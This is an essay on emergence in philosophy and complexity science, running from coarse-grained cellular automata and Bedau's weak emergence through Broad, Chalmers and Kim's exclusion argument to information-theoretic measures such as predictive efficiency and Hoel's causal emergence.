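Physicists rarely want the exact state of every part, so an irreducible process might still be easy to predict in the respects that matter. Israeli and Goldenfeld tested this on the 256 elementary cellular automata. Each automaton is a row of cells in state 0 or 1, and a cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of its two neighbours. These three cells have eight possible combinations of states, from 000 to 111, and a rule assigns a 0 or a 1 to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules.

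They divided the row into blocks of *N* cells and looked for a coarse-graining *f* that replaces each block by a single cell. It succeeds if there is an automaton *B* such that, for every starting row *x* of the original automaton *A*,

*f*(*A*ᴺ(*x*)) = *B*(*f*(*x*)).

Running the original for *N* steps and then discarding detail gives the same result as discarding detail first and then running *B* for one step.

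Rule 146 produces patterns that look random. It gives a cell the state 1 if the neighbourhood is 111, 100 or 001, and the state 0 otherwise. Suppose the cells are grouped into blocks of three, and a block counts as 1 only if all three of its cells are 1. The coarse automaton is then rule 128, in which a cell is 1 only if it and both its neighbours were 1. One can confirm this by hand, because under rule 146 three 1s in a row can come only from five 1s in a row. So a run of 1s loses one cell at each end at every step, and no new run of three or more appears. A run of one hundred 1s shrinks to 40 after 30 steps, whatever happens in the random-looking region around it.

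Some other coarse-grainings keep different information:

| Original rule | Block size | What the coarse cell records | Coarse automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 | 2 | whether the two cells are equal | rule 150 |
| 184, a simple model of traffic | 2 | the number of cars: none, one or two | a three-state automaton that shows empty road, flowing traffic and jams |
| 110 | 5 | whether the block is 01010 | rule 0, in which every cell becomes 0 |

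Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained 240 of the 256 rules, though not all into simpler ones. They failed with the other 16, which are rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their mirror images and 0–1 reversals. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, used a faster search to examine blocks of up to seven cells and found 56 new transitions between elementary rules. It remained unknown whether the 16 can be coarse-grained at all.

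Rule 110 is the important case for irreducibility, because it can act as a universal computer and was the only elementary rule proven undecidable. Its reduction to rule 0 is exact but nearly useless, since it records only that the sequence 01010, which rule 110 never produces, disappears after the start. A better example is a universal automaton with 14 states per cell, designed by Jürgen Albert and Karel Culik. If its unspecified rules are filled in suitably, grouping its cells in pairs reduces it to a four-state automaton in which nothing ever changes. This description tracks three kinds of persistent structure and omits the rest. An irreducible process can therefore have predictable macro properties, but in the proven examples those properties capture rather little of what the process does.

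Israeli and Goldenfeld expect reduction to a simpler automaton to be more likely with larger blocks. The rule for a large block has an enormous table, but a short program can generate it from the original rule, so the table is full of regularities. With blocks of two, about a third of the elementary rules reduced to a two-state automaton, compared with one in 16 million randomly chosen four-state automata. They have numerical evidence for the general claim but no proof.

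### Limits of the observer or features of the world?

Many critics regard weak emergence as a fact about what people can work out. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports the philosopher Jessica Wilson's objection that a definition based on derivability can only be about knowledge. Recent work often takes the same view. *Quantum Processes under Epistemic Constraints* (2026) notes that writers often describe weak emergence as an apparent effect of limited human access to fine detail. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) defines emergence relative to an observer. An observer with unlimited computing power could simply run the Game of Life, while a limited one has to learn about gliders and their collisions.

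Bedau answers that the definition concerns which derivations exist, whether or not anyone has found them. If someone discovered a shortcut for deriving some property, that would show the property had never been weakly emergent. Even a being that could calculate at any speed would have to go through every step to derive a weakly emergent property. This reply seems right about the definition, but it leaves open whether weak emergence marks anything important in the world.

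Bedau concedes that emergence is sometimes merely epistemological, as when a messy pattern happens to emit six evenly spaced gliders. The only explanation in that case is the history of each cell. A glider gun that emits the same six gliders is different, because many arrangements of cells are glider guns, and any that shoots the same kind of glider would have produced the same stream. Similarly, a transit strike that puts too many cars on the road causes a jam no matter which cars they are. Bedau holds that such regularities reveal an objective macro structure, which a list of micro histories leaves out.

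The coarse-graining results support the first reply but qualify it. Whether an exact coarse rule exists for a given *f* is a mathematical fact, independent of the observer. But a single automaton can have several valid coarse-grainings, and people choose among them according to their interests. Israeli and Goldenfeld consider whether the choice of description is subjective or dictated by the system, and answer that "it is both". Weak emergence is therefore objective once a property is specified, and it makes little sense to call a whole system weakly emergent without specifying one. *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) goes further and attributes irreducibility to a failure to identify the relevant variables. That is too strong, because a good choice of variables answers a different question, and the original one remains undecidable.

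The results are a bigger problem for Bedau's appeal to robust regularities, because a regularity often makes a shortcut possible. One of Bedau's glider guns emits a glider every 46 steps. Anyone who has simulated a full cycle knows that an undisturbed gun will emit *n* more gliders in the next 46*n* steps. Similarly, the shrinking runs of rule 146 are a robust macro-level fact, but they are not weakly emergent, because rule 128 predicts them.

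Bedau's paper contains a possible answer. In "2-2 Life", a variant in which both birth and survival require exactly two live neighbours, almost every starting pattern spreads into a growing, chaotic mass. Researchers know this only from watching many runs, and Bedau does not allow empirical laws as steps in a derivation, so the growth is still weakly emergent even though it is expected. But this answer fails for an exact coarse-graining, which follows from the micro rule alone. For rule 146, a proof needs to cover only the 2⁹ = 512 possible states of three neighbouring blocks. Robustness and underivability are therefore separate properties, and it is robustness that supports Bedau's claim about objective structure.

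## The view that emergent properties have causal powers of their own

In Bedau's examples, cells and organisms follow their own rules throughout, and the patterns they form add nothing to those rules. Defenders of strong emergence make two claims about wholes they think are different. One is that nobody could deduce certain properties of these wholes from the parts, even in principle and with unlimited computing power. The other is that these properties have effects the parts alone would not produce. The two claims often appear together, but an argument for the first does not establish the second.

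### Broad's laws between levels

C. D. Broad gave the first claim its classic form in *The Mind and Its Place in Nature* (1925). He argues that to predict what a whole will do, we need to know both how each part behaves separately and how their behaviours combine. Neither follows from the other, and even the rule for adding forces came from experiment. If one tap fills a tank at three litres a minute and another at five, the two together may not deliver eight, since they might draw on the same pipe.

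In mechanics, one rule of combination covers so many cases that someone who has never seen a clock can work out what it will do from its springs and wheels. Chemists in 1925 had no such rule, so they could learn the properties of silver chloride only from samples of it. Broad accepted that silver, chlorine and their arrangement completely determine those properties, so supervenience holds. But the law that connects the elements and their arrangement to the properties might not be a special case of a more general law. Broad called such laws "trans-ordinal" because they link things of one order of complexity to things of the next. Once discovered, a trans-ordinal law is as useful for prediction as any other.

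To distinguish emergent properties from those that are merely hard to calculate, Broad imagined a "mathematical archangel" who can see atoms and perform any calculation. If ammonia's chemistry follows from its particles, the archangel could deduce that the gas dissolves readily in water. The archangel could also predict how the gas would change the lining of the nose and the olfactory nerves, but not that a smell would accompany these changes. Christen and Franklin object that smell results from molecules acting on receptors in the nose, which chemistry can explain. This is true, but it explains only the physical changes, which the archangel could already predict.

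Broad was much surer that smells are emergent than that chemical or biological properties are. He conceded that when a law involves only movement and arrangement, it is always possible that it looks emergent just because we know too little about the microstructure or are not good enough at mathematics.

### Consciousness as the one clear case

The philosopher David Chalmers defends a modern version of Broad's position. In *Varieties of Emergence* (2002), the workshop paper behind a well-known 2006 chapter, he calls a phenomenon strongly emergent if nobody could deduce the truths about it, even in principle, from truths about the lower level. He finds only one clear case, consciousness. He counts a system as conscious if there is something it is like to be that system.

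He gives two reasons. A colour-blind scientist who knew every physical fact about the brain still could not deduce what it is like to see red. A world physically identical to ours but without consciousness also seems logically coherent. If so, the physical facts do not entail the facts about consciousness. Both arguments rely on what people can conceive or deduce, which is uncertain evidence about what follows from a complete physics.

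Chalmers holds that duplicating a brain state would duplicate the conscious experience, but only because further laws of nature connect the two, much like Broad's trans-ordinal laws. Given those laws and every physical fact, a being of unlimited intelligence could deduce all other facts, including those of chemistry, biology and economics. Someone who knows where every atom is at every moment knows where the molecules are, even without deriving the laws of chemistry.

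In *Emergence: Core ideas and issues* (2006), Kim proposes a test for such claims. If we know that people feel pain whenever certain nerve fibres ("C-fibres") fire, we can predict Jones's pain from Jones's nerves. This does not refute the emergentist, because the prediction relies on a law linking the two levels, and the emergentist regards that law as unexplained. A real reduction starts by defining the property by its causes and effects. For example, a substance is transparent if it lets light through, so physicists need only explain how its molecules do that. Pain would be reducible in this way if being in pain simply meant being in a state that injury causes and that causes avoidance. Kim says most philosophers of mind accept some definition of this kind, but he doubts, as Chalmers does, that one can capture how pain feels.

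Even if both are right, consciousness might still have no effects. Chalmers distinguishes emergent qualities from emergent behaviour. A quality could be new and impossible to deduce while the brain's physical processes ran exactly as they would without it. Philosophers call a quality that has no effects an epiphenomenon. Chalmers says he does not know whether any emergent causation exists.

### Kim's exclusion argument

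Kim thinks that emergentists cannot accept emergent properties that have no effects, since they want minds to explain why people build bridges. They need downward causation, in which the whole or a macro property affects the parts.

A whole can have causal powers that none of its parts has. Kim (1999), in *Making Sense of Emergence*, gives the example of a one-kilogram vase that falls from a window and scatters the molecules in its path. The vase's mass has these effects, though no part of the vase weighs a kilogram. The neuroscientist Roger Sperry made a stronger claim, that a whole moves its own parts, as an eddy carries drops of water along. Kim objects that the eddy consists of those drops moving in that way. If the eddy's motion at noon depends on how a certain drop is moving at noon, it cannot also cause the drop to move that way at noon. This circularity does not arise if the eddy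 affects the drop's motion a second later.

However, Kim argues that even delayed downward causation fails if the macro property is emergent. Let *M* be a pain and *P* the neural state from which it emerges. The pain leads to a worry, *M*\*, which emerges from another neural state, *P*\*. The argument, with its premises named, runs as follows:

1. **Distinctness.** *P* guarantees *M*, but *M* is neither identical with *P* nor reducible to it.
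2. **Efficacy.** *M* causes *M*\*.
3. **Dependence.** *P*\* guarantees *M*\*, whatever happened earlier. *M* can therefore cause *M*\* only by causing *P*\*, which is downward causation. (In the same way, a painkiller stops pain by changing the state of the nerves.)
4. **Completeness.** *P*\* is a physical event, so it has a sufficient physical cause. In this case the cause is *P*.
5. **Exclusion.** If an event has a sufficient cause, nothing distinct from that cause and occurring at the same time also causes it, except where two causes each do the whole job independently, as when two bullets each kill the same man.
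6. **No systematic coincidence.** Such double causation does not occur every time a mind affects a body.
7. **Conclusion.** *M* does not cause *P*\*, and so does not cause *M*\* either.

The emergentist must then accept either that emergent properties cause nothing or that they reduce to their bases, in which case they are not emergent in the strong sense.

*The Downward Causation Argument against Emergentism* (2023) quotes Kim's version of Completeness: "If a physical event has a cause, it has a physical cause." The argument requires that physical cause to be sufficient, but it does not require physical causes to be the only ones. In *Emergence, Exclusion, and the Proper Subset of Powers Strategy*, Bennett (2024) avoids Kim's usual term, "closure", because it suggests that physical effects have only physical causes, which would settle the matter in advance.

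In both of his papers Kim also tries to do without Completeness. He argues that *P* guarantees *M*, and *M*, as a sufficient cause, guarantees *P*\*, so *P* guarantees *P*\* and can replace *M* as its cause. This seems weak, because if *P* leads to *P*\* only because *M* has the power to produce *P*\*, then *M* is essential to the result. Kim replies that *P*, *M* and *P*\* cannot form a causal chain, because *P* does not cause *M*. But that does not show that *P* would have led to *P*\* without *M*'s power, so the argument still needs Completeness against someone who believes in new powers.

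### Replies to Kim

Jessica Wilson argues in *Metaphysical Emergence* (2021) that two replies are workable, each corresponding to a kind of emergence. Both compare the powers of a property with those of its base. Wilson's "weak" emergence differs from Bedau's. In *Not So Weak Emergence*, Paolini Paoletti (2024) quotes her definition, which says that on a given occasion the emergent property depends on its base and has some, but not all, of the base's powers.

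For example, a gas at high pressure can push a piston. The exact arrangement of its molecules can do this too, and can also jolt one particular speck of dust on the wall at one particular instant. When the piston moves, the pressure and the arrangement share a single power, so they are not separate causes like two bullets. This reply rejects Exclusion, since both can cause the movement without causing it twice over. It lets macro properties have effects, but its drawback is that the pressure has no power that the molecules lack. Bennett likewise argues that sharing powers has more drawbacks than it first appears to have.

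In Wilson's "strong" emergence, the property has at least one power that its base lacks. This view rejects Completeness, the principle that every physical event has a sufficient physical cause, as do Gillett (2002) and Zhok (2019), in *Making room for emergence*. If some physical events lack such a cause, the emergent property can supply what is missing. This is logically possible, but it is a claim about physics, so it requires physical evidence. Wilson (2024), in *Precis of Metaphysical Emergence*, finds weak emergence plausible for complex systems, ordinary objects, consciousness and free will, but argues for strong emergence only in the case of free will. McLaughlin (2024), in *Wilson on Metaphysical Emergence*, identifies this as libertarian free will, meaning choices that earlier events do not determine. Whether people have any such freedom is at least as controversial as strong emergence.

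Some philosophers reject Exclusion because they think it assumes too demanding an idea of causation. According to *Emerging from the Causal Drain* (Corry, 2013), the most prominent objection to Kim is that his argument does not apply to some notions of causation. On one such notion, one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. Without the pain (*M*), the neural state that guarantees it (*P*) would have been absent too, and so presumably would its effects. Both then count as causes. Kim replies that *P* also qualifies as a cause on this notion, but that does not disqualify *M*. The objection works for this notion of causation, although it gives *M* no powers beyond those of *P*.

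A further reply is that a whole acts on its parts only by constraining them. The parts obey their own laws, which leave many courses open, and the organisation of the whole determines which one they take. Christen and Franklin call this "weak causal emergence" and note that self-organising systems create boundary conditions that later change how their parts behave. An ant trail, for example, keeps ants on a route, but every ant still follows the scent. De Wolf and Holvoet's two-way link between levels is also this kind of influence. On this account, the whole matters, but Efficacy should not be read as requiring *M* to be a sufficient cause in competition with *P*.

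This is surely how most wholes influence their parts, but it does not give the wholes new powers. The trail consists of scent left by other ants, and a full micro description includes where that scent is. Kim had already granted that complex systems have powers that simpler ones lack, and he attributed those powers to the arrangement of the parts. He regarded the arrangement as the base from which further properties emerge, not as emergent itself.

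### What complexity researchers mean by downward causation

Christen and Franklin also surveyed complexity researchers, emailing 32 questions to students of the Santa Fe Institute's 2002 summer school and to researchers at the institute. Of the 60 students, 32 replied, but only 6 of the 50 researchers did.

| Statement | Students who agreed | Researchers who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| The concept of emergence is important for complexity science | 93% | 67% |
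| "Emergence" is a buzzword to avoid | 15% | 33% |
| It is a filler term, to replace once the thing is understood | 22% | 16% |
| Emergence requires downward causation | 75% | 62% |

The respondents apparently understood downward causation as a result of how the parts are organised, such as a feedback mechanism, and not as something that overrides the laws of the parts. The last row is therefore weaker support for Sperry than it looks. When asked whether emergent phenomena are reducible to the lower level, the students split almost evenly between "already", "in time" and "never". The researchers answered similarly, but more of them chose "already".

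These numbers are weak evidence. Each researcher who answered counts for about 17 percentage points. No number of people out of six or fewer comes to 62%, so at least one of the published figures must be wrong. Nobody had tested whether respondents understood the questions, and those who replied may care more about emergence than those who did not. Christen and Franklin say they consider the results only with substantial hesitation.

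They conclude that emergence in complexity science is compatible with most forms of reductionism and does not involve the downward causation that worries philosophers. Their reading of the field's literature supports this conclusion better than their survey does. Researchers who study cellular automata explain gliders by the rules for single cells, and those who simulate termites explain woodpiles by the rules for single termites. The survey supports the conclusion only in part, since about a third of the students thought that emergent phenomena would never be reducible.

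### Unpredictable components in biochemical networks

Some biologists claim a strong form of emergence, though in a sense of their own. Boogerd, Bruggeman and colleagues (2005), in *Emergence and Its Place in Nature*, find two conditions in Broad's definition and treat either as enough for emergence. Under the "vertical" condition, nobody could explain the whole even from full knowledge of how its parts behave inside it. Under the "horizontal" condition, nobody could predict how the parts behave inside the whole from how they behave alone or in simpler systems. Consciousness may meet the vertical condition. Boogerd and colleagues claim that living cells meet only the horizontal one, so biologists can still explain everything a cell does mechanistically.

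They restrict the comparison to simpler systems because prediction would be trivial if a biologist could use knowledge of larger systems that contain the cell. But if the biologist knew the parts only in isolation, even the weight of a heap of sand would count as emergent, since a single grain doesn't show that weights add up.

Their example is a chain of reactions. Enzyme 1 makes substance X₁, enzyme 2 turns X₁ into X₂, and enzyme 3 removes X₂. If *v*₁, *v*₂ and *v*₃ are the rates of the three reactions, then

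*d*X₁/*dt* = *v*₁ − *v*₂ and *d*X₂/*dt* = *v*₂ − *v*₃.

A biochemist can study the first half of the chain by holding X₂ constant, and the second half by holding X₁ constant. Each half may be stable, meaning it returns to its steady level after a disturbance, even though the complete chain is unstable.

Some invented numbers show how. Suppose that X₂ speeds up enzyme 1, and let *x*₁ and *x*₂ be the amounts by which the two substances exceed their steady levels. For small disturbances, let

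*dx*₁/*dt* = 2*x*₂ − *x*₁ and *dx*₂/*dt* = *x*₁ − *x*₂.

Any excess of X₁ dies away if *x*₂ stays at zero, and the same holds for X₂ if *x*₁ stays at zero. But when the halves are joined and start with *x*₁ = 3 and *x*₂ = 2, both rates of change equal +1, so both excesses grow. More X₂ leads to more X₁, which leads to more X₂. In general, the chain becomes unstable when the product of the halves' effects on each other (2 × 1 here) is greater than the product of their own corrections (1 × 1), so each half must influence the other.

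Boogerd and colleagues conclude that nobody could use the simpler systems to predict, even in principle, how the enzymes behave in the complete chain. The example does not seem to support that conclusion. Anyone who varies the fixed level of X₂ while studying the first half will find that X₂ speeds up enzyme 1, and can then calculate the instability. This calculation does not need experiments that copy the conditions of the whole cell, which Boogerd and colleagues forbid because they would assume what the biologist wants to predict. Boogerd and colleagues also describe a method in which researchers measure each enzyme in the laboratory, combine the rate equations and compute how the system changes. They write that the properties of the isolated enzymes are enough to determine everything a bacterium can do.

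The case does show that stable pieces can form an unstable whole, and that a biologist who studies the pieces under only one set of conditions will miss this. The instability is emergent in Wimsatt's sense because it depends on how the parts interact, but it doesn't give the network a power that the interacting enzymes lack.

### Evidence for a strong case

If emergent behaviour exists, physicists could in principle detect it. They would work out the laws governing the parts from simple systems, calculate what the parts should do in a complex one, and find that they do something else. Sodium ions in a conscious brain, for example, might move differently from sodium ions under the same electrical and chemical forces in a dish. The difference would have to appear whenever the parts were organised in the same way, and remain after better calculations and a search for overlooked parts or forces.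 A physicist could then write a special law for particles in that organisation, but Chalmers points out that this would only describe the same discovery in different terms.

No such departure is known. In 2002, Chalmers knew of no compelling evidence for one and thought quantum mechanics was the most likely place to find it. In some interpretations, a quantum system normally changes smoothly, according to the Schrödinger equation, but jumps when measured. If only certain large-scale arrangements count as measurements, the law governing the jump would be a law about wholes. But other interpretations have no such jump, and those that do differ on what counts as a measurement. The undecidable magnets of Gu and colleagues are not evidence of such a departure either, because every spin in them contributes to the energy by the same rule.

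The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder argues on her blog, *Backreaction* (2020), that strong emergence would require objects whose behaviour conflicts with the standard model of particle physics, and that there is no reason to expect this even of consciousness or free will. The first point holds for emergent behaviour, and it is a serious objection to Wilson's strong kind because the standard model has done so well in experiments. It does not hold for a quality that has no physical effects, since such a quality would not conflict with any physical theory, but no measurement could detect it either. The case for such a quality therefore depends entirely on arguments like the one about the colour-blind scientist. Even if these arguments succeed, they show only that experience cannot be deduced, not that it has causal powers.

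## The view that emergence is a measurable gain from describing the whole

A description of the whole can be better than a description of the parts, even if wholes never change the laws that their parts follow. Several researchers have tried to measure how much better. On their view, a macro property is emergent if using it to describe the system brings a measurable gain.

Rizi (2026), in *What is emergence, after all?*, explains emergence as compression. It is present when a coarse-graining discards most micro-level detail and what remains still predicts the system's behaviour. The temperature of a gas of *N* molecules fluctuates by a fraction of about 1/√*N*, which is 10 per cent for 100 molecules but one part in ten billion for 10²⁰. At the larger size, a single number can replace an enormous list of molecular details. The count of live cells on a Game of Life board is also a compression,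 but it predicts too little to qualify as emergent.

A reductionist can accept all of this. *Emergence as the conversion of information* describes a "null hypothesis" that macro descriptions are useful only because computing power is limited, and that the micro level contains all the information. Rejecting this hypothesis requires a measure showing that the macro description does something better than the micro description.

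### Entropy and mutual information

The entropy of a variable *X* is the average uncertainty about its value, in bits:

*H*(*X*) = Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ (1/*p*(*x*)).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and four equally likely states have 2 bits. The mutual information between *X* and *Y* is the amount by which learning *X* reduces the uncertainty about *Y*, on average:

*I*(*X*; *Y*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* given *X*).

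According to a theorem called the data processing inequality, a macro state computed from a micro state cannot carry more information about the future than the micro state does. A measure of emergence therefore can't simply compare the information at the two levels, because the macro level would never have more. James Crutchfield and Cosma Shalizi instead divide the information by the memory that prediction requires. Erik Hoel changes how often each state occurs, and Fernando Rosas and colleagues compare the whole with its parts taken one at a time.

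### Predictive efficiency

Crutchfield, a physicist, and Shalizi use a theory called computational mechanics, which sorts a system's possible histories into "causal states". Two histories belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for everything that could happen next. A lamp that goes on and off every second has two causal states, because its future depends only on whether it is on or off now. A series of fair coin tosses has one, because no history helps to predict the next toss.

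The statistical complexity *C* is the entropy of the causal states, which is the information that the best possible prediction requires. It is 1 bit for the lamp and 0 for the coin. (Shalizi, Shalizi and Haslinger, in *Quantifying Self-Organization with Optimal Predictors*, use a rise in *C* over time as a test of self-organisation.) The information that the past carries about the future is

*E* = *I*(past; future).

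*Computational Mechanics* proves that *E* is never greater than *C*. The ratio *E*/*C* is the predictive efficiency, the share of the stored information that helps predict the future.

Suppose a fan stands next to the lamp. Each second the fan stays on or off with probability 0.9 and otherwise switches. The best prediction of lamp and fan together requires the present state of both, so *C* is 2 bits. Knowing the present state still leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the fan's next state. When the present state is all that matters, *E* is *C* minus this uncertainty, so *E* = 1.53 bits and the efficiency is 0.77. A description that leaves out the fan has *C* = *E* = 1 bit and an efficiency of 1.

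Shalizi and Moore, in *What Is a Macrostate?*, call one set of variables emergent from another if it is a coarse-graining of the other and its predictive efficiency is higher. They apply this to a cubic centimetre of argon at a fixed temperature and pressure, where the only macro variable left to fluctuate is the internal energy:

| | Macro level | Micro level |
|---|---|---|
| Time step | 1 millisecond | 1 nanosecond |
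| *C* | 33.3 bits | 6.6 × 10²⁰ bits |
| *E* | 28.9 bits | 3.3 × 10²⁰ bits |
| *E*/*C* | 0.87 | 0.5 |

The micro level provides vastly more information about the future, but half of the information needed to describe the molecules is useless for prediction. The two levels use different time steps, which Shalizi and Moore note puts the macro level at a disadvantage. The macro efficiency would be almost 1 if both levels used the short step, and the micro efficiency would be almost 0 if both used the long one. Some coarse-grainings lower the efficiency, which Crutchfield calls "submergence".

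The definition makes precise the idea that thermodynamics emerges from the motion of molecules, but it also counts some odd cases as emergent. The lamp is emergent from the lamp and fan, although it is one of the two parts and leaving out the fan reveals nothing about the whole. The definition also excludes cases that most people would include. A finite Game of Life board eventually settles into a repeating cycle, after which its present state leaves no uncertainty about the next. *E* then equals *C*, so the efficiency of the full description is 1 and no pattern on the board can be more efficient.

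The result also depends on which quantities someone decides to observe. Shalizi and Moore accept this, but they argue that the dynamics settle the rest. An observer who starts with a few variables may find that their past values help to predict them. A magnet's response to a magnetic field, for example, depends on the fields it has been in before. The observer can then add the magnetisation to the description, after which the history no longer matters. For any starting set of observations, there is a unique coarsest description that predicts them as well as possible. (Crutchfield's "intrinsic" emergence, in which the system itself makes use of the pattern, is a separate idea.)

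### Effective information

Hoel, a neuroscientist, introduced a different measure with Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi in 2013. If an experimenter could put a system into any of its *n* states and chose each equally often, the mutual information between the chosen state and the next one would be the system's "effective information".

Take a system with four states. From state 1, 2 or 3 it moves to one of those three at random, and from state 4 it stays where it is:

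| State now | Next: 1 | Next: 2 | Next: 3 | Next: 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If all four starting states are equally likely, so are all four next states, which gives an entropy of 2 bits. Knowing the starting state leaves log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits of uncertainty about the next state in three cases out of four, and none in the fourth. The average is 1.19 bits, so the effective information is 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits.

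Merging states 1, 2 and 3 into one macro state gives the system two macro states, and it always stays in the one it is in. The experimenter sets each equally often, and the next macro state is certain, so the effective information is 1 bit. Hoel calls a gain of this kind, here 0.19 bits, "causal emergence".

Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, gives the general case. With eight states, seven of which move at random among themselves, the micro level has about 0.54 bits. With a hundred states it has about 0.08, while the macro level always has 1. The formula

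effective information = log₂ *n* × (determinism − degeneracy)

shows why merging can help. Determinism is 1 when every state has a single possible successor and 0 when the next state is completely random. Degeneracy is 0 when the next states are spread evenly and 1 when every state leads to the same one. Merging states reduces log₂ *n*, but it can raise the difference in brackets by more. In the example this difference rises from 0.41 to 1.

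The gain does not require randomness. Hoel describes a deterministic network of six logic gates in which many states lead to the same next state. Its effective information is 2.43 bits at the micro level and 3 bits for the best macro description. There is no gain when every state has exactly one successor and exactly one predecessor, because the micro level already has the maximum effective information.

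Hoel compares the gain to an error-correcting code. A sender on a noisy line does better to use only signals the receiver can tell apart. States 1, 2 and 3 have indistinguishable effects, so it makes sense to treat them as one signal.

### The choice of interventions

The comparison uses two different experiments, however. Setting each of the four micro states equally often puts the system into the merged state three times out of four. Setting each macro state equally often puts it there only half the time. If both levels use the same experiment, the difference disappears:

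| Experiment | Micro level | Macro level |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the four micro states equally often | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| Each of the two macro states equally often | 1 bit | 1 bit |

For the micro level in the second row, states 1, 2 and 3 each occur one time in six. Hoel's gain comes from comparing the first micro figure with the second macro figure. The theoretical computer scientist Aaronson makes this objection with an eight-state example in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)* and concludes that causal emergence is a matter of normalisation. He adds that no reductionist denies that macro-level causes exist.

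Hoel replies that each level needs its own experiment. Someone testing whether a switch controls a lamp sets the switch to "up" and "down" equally often, without counting how many arrangements of atoms correspond to each position. This is a good reason to use the second experiment when studying the switch, but it doesn't explain why a comparison between levels should use a different experiment for each. The objection therefore seems correct for effective information.

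Rosas and colleagues object that equal interventions include transitions that the system may never make in practice. *A Law of Emergence* (2025) likewise warns that a badly chosen intervention may reveal more about the intervention than about the system. It proposes fixing the macro states and spreading the probability as evenly as possible over the micro states within each. This specifies how to carry out a macro intervention, but not how often to choose each macro state.

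Merging states that behave differently creates a further problem. Suppose that state 3 now moves to state 4 with probability 0.3, and otherwise to 1, 2 or 3 at random as before. Merging states 1, 2 and 3 still raises the effective information, from 0.69 to 0.76 bits. The merged state has a 10 per cent chance of moving to state 4 in the macro model, but the real chance is 30 per cent from state 3 and zero from the other two. It is therefore ambiguous what "set the system to the merged state" means. Eberhardt and Lee (2022) make this criticism of Hoel's account in *Causal Emergence*. They attribute the problem to the averaging and the equal interventions, which they regard as extraneous to the system. They also show that when a model is simplified by both merging states and leaving out variables, the order can change the result.

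This error cannot arise in Israeli and Goldenfeld's exact coarse-grainings of cellular automata, because the macro rule must agree with the micro rule for every starting state. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) points out that a search for the highest effective information does not account for such disagreement. Later methods require the macro states to predict the micro states to a set accuracy. This requirement also helps in choosing the macro variable, which the original theory left to a search that is infeasible for large systems. *Finding emergence in data by maximizing effective information* (2023) proposes learning the macro variable from observations instead.

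Researchers have nevertheless applied the measure to real data. According to the review *Emergence: from physics to biology, sociology, and computer science* (2025), Klein and colleagues examined protein networks from more than 1,800 species, with over eight million interactions. Causal emergence was generally greater in multicellular organisms than in single-celled ones. However, this result depends on how one converts a map of which proteins interact into a table of transition probabilities.

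### Causal Emergence 2.0

Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, revises the theory to meet these objections. (The journal version, *Quantifying emergent complexity*, appeared in January 2026.) The new score leaves out the factor log₂ *n*:

*CP* = determinism − degeneracy.

*CP* stands for "causal primitives". For the original four-state system, it is 0.41 at the micro level and 1 at the macro level. Hoel still recommends equal interventions at each level, but argues that emergence no longer depends on them. The example supports this, since *CP* still rises from 0.41 to 0.81 when both levels use the first experiment in the table above.

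This is because *CP* equals the mutual information divided by log₂ *n*, the most that a system with *n* states could have. Both levels carry 0.81 bits, but the maximum is 2 bits for four states and 1 bit for two. The revised score is therefore a kind of efficiency, like *E*/*C*. It also detects emergence where the first version did not. If eight states form two groups of four and the system moves at random within its group, the effective information is 1 bit at both levels, but *CP* rises from 1/3 to 1.

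This answers Aaronson's objection but weakens Hoel's case that macro descriptions contribute something beyond compression. Any compression that loses no predictive information gives a higher *CP* with the same number of bits, so his case depends on reading *CP* as a measure of causation.

Comolatti and Hoel (2025), in *Consilience in Causation*, defend that reading. They examined over a dozen measures of causal strength from philosophy, statistics, psychology and other fields, and found cases of causal emergence with all of them. One measure, due to the philosopher Ellery Eells, is the probability of an effect given the cause, minus its probability without the cause. If interventions set each state of the four-state system equally often, state 1 causes itself with strength 1/3 − 2/9 = 1/9, while the merged state causes itself with strength 1 − 0 = 1.

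Part of this increase comes from changing the effect, because it is easier to bring about "1, 2 or 3" than exactly 1. If the effect is "1, 2 or 3" in both cases, the strength of state 1 as a cause is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3, which is still less than 1. State 1 guarantees this effect but is not necessary for it, since states 2 and 3 would also bring it about. Hoel makes the same point about a thermostat. For it to read 20°C, the room must be at that temperature, but the particles in the room need not be in one exact arrangement.

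This seems to be the best argument for the theory, since it identifies something that a macro description gets right about causes. However, Comolatti and Hoel also show that most of the measures combine the same two quantities, sufficiency and necessity, and that some are identical, so the agreement among so many measures is weaker evidence than it appears. Dewhurst (2020) argues in *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns* that the original theory's reliance on interventions supports only an epistemic form of emergence, which concerns what people can know.

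### Comparing every scale

The first version of Hoel's theory identified a single best macro level, and the second followed one path from the micro level upwards. Jansma and Hoel (2025), in *Engineering Emergence*, instead compare every possible way of grouping the states. A grouping counts as emergent if its *CP* is higher than that of every finer grouping whose groups can be merged to form it.

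For the four-state system there are 15 groupings, and only these contribute:

| Grouping | *CP* | Gain over the best finer grouping |
|---|---|---|
| No states merged | 0.41 | – |
| Any two of states 1, 2 and 3 merged (three ways) | 0.58 | 0.17 |
| States 1, 2 and 3 merged | 1 | 0.42 |

A grouping that merges state 4 with any of the others makes the score worse. Jansma and Hoel used the same method on a system of five states: a source, a two-state cycle and two end states. Of its 52 groupings, the one that separates source, cycle and end states adds the most. They also grew networks in which new nodes were more likely to attach to well-connected ones. Most of the gains lay close to the micro level when this preference was weak, and close to the top when it was strong. The gains were most widely and unevenly spread near the strength of preference that produces "scale-free" networks.

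This answers the charge that the choice of macro variable is arbitrary, because nobody has to choose one. The method is limited in practice, though. Eight states can already be grouped in 4,140 ways, the largest networks had only 40 states, and every transition probability must be known in advance. Someone must also still choose the micro states. Jansma and Hoel keep macro models that disagree with the micro dynamics, which the earlier paper on Causal Emergence 2.0 rejected. They write that checking for such disagreement made no significant difference, but they do not show the data, so Eberhardt and Lee's objection remains.

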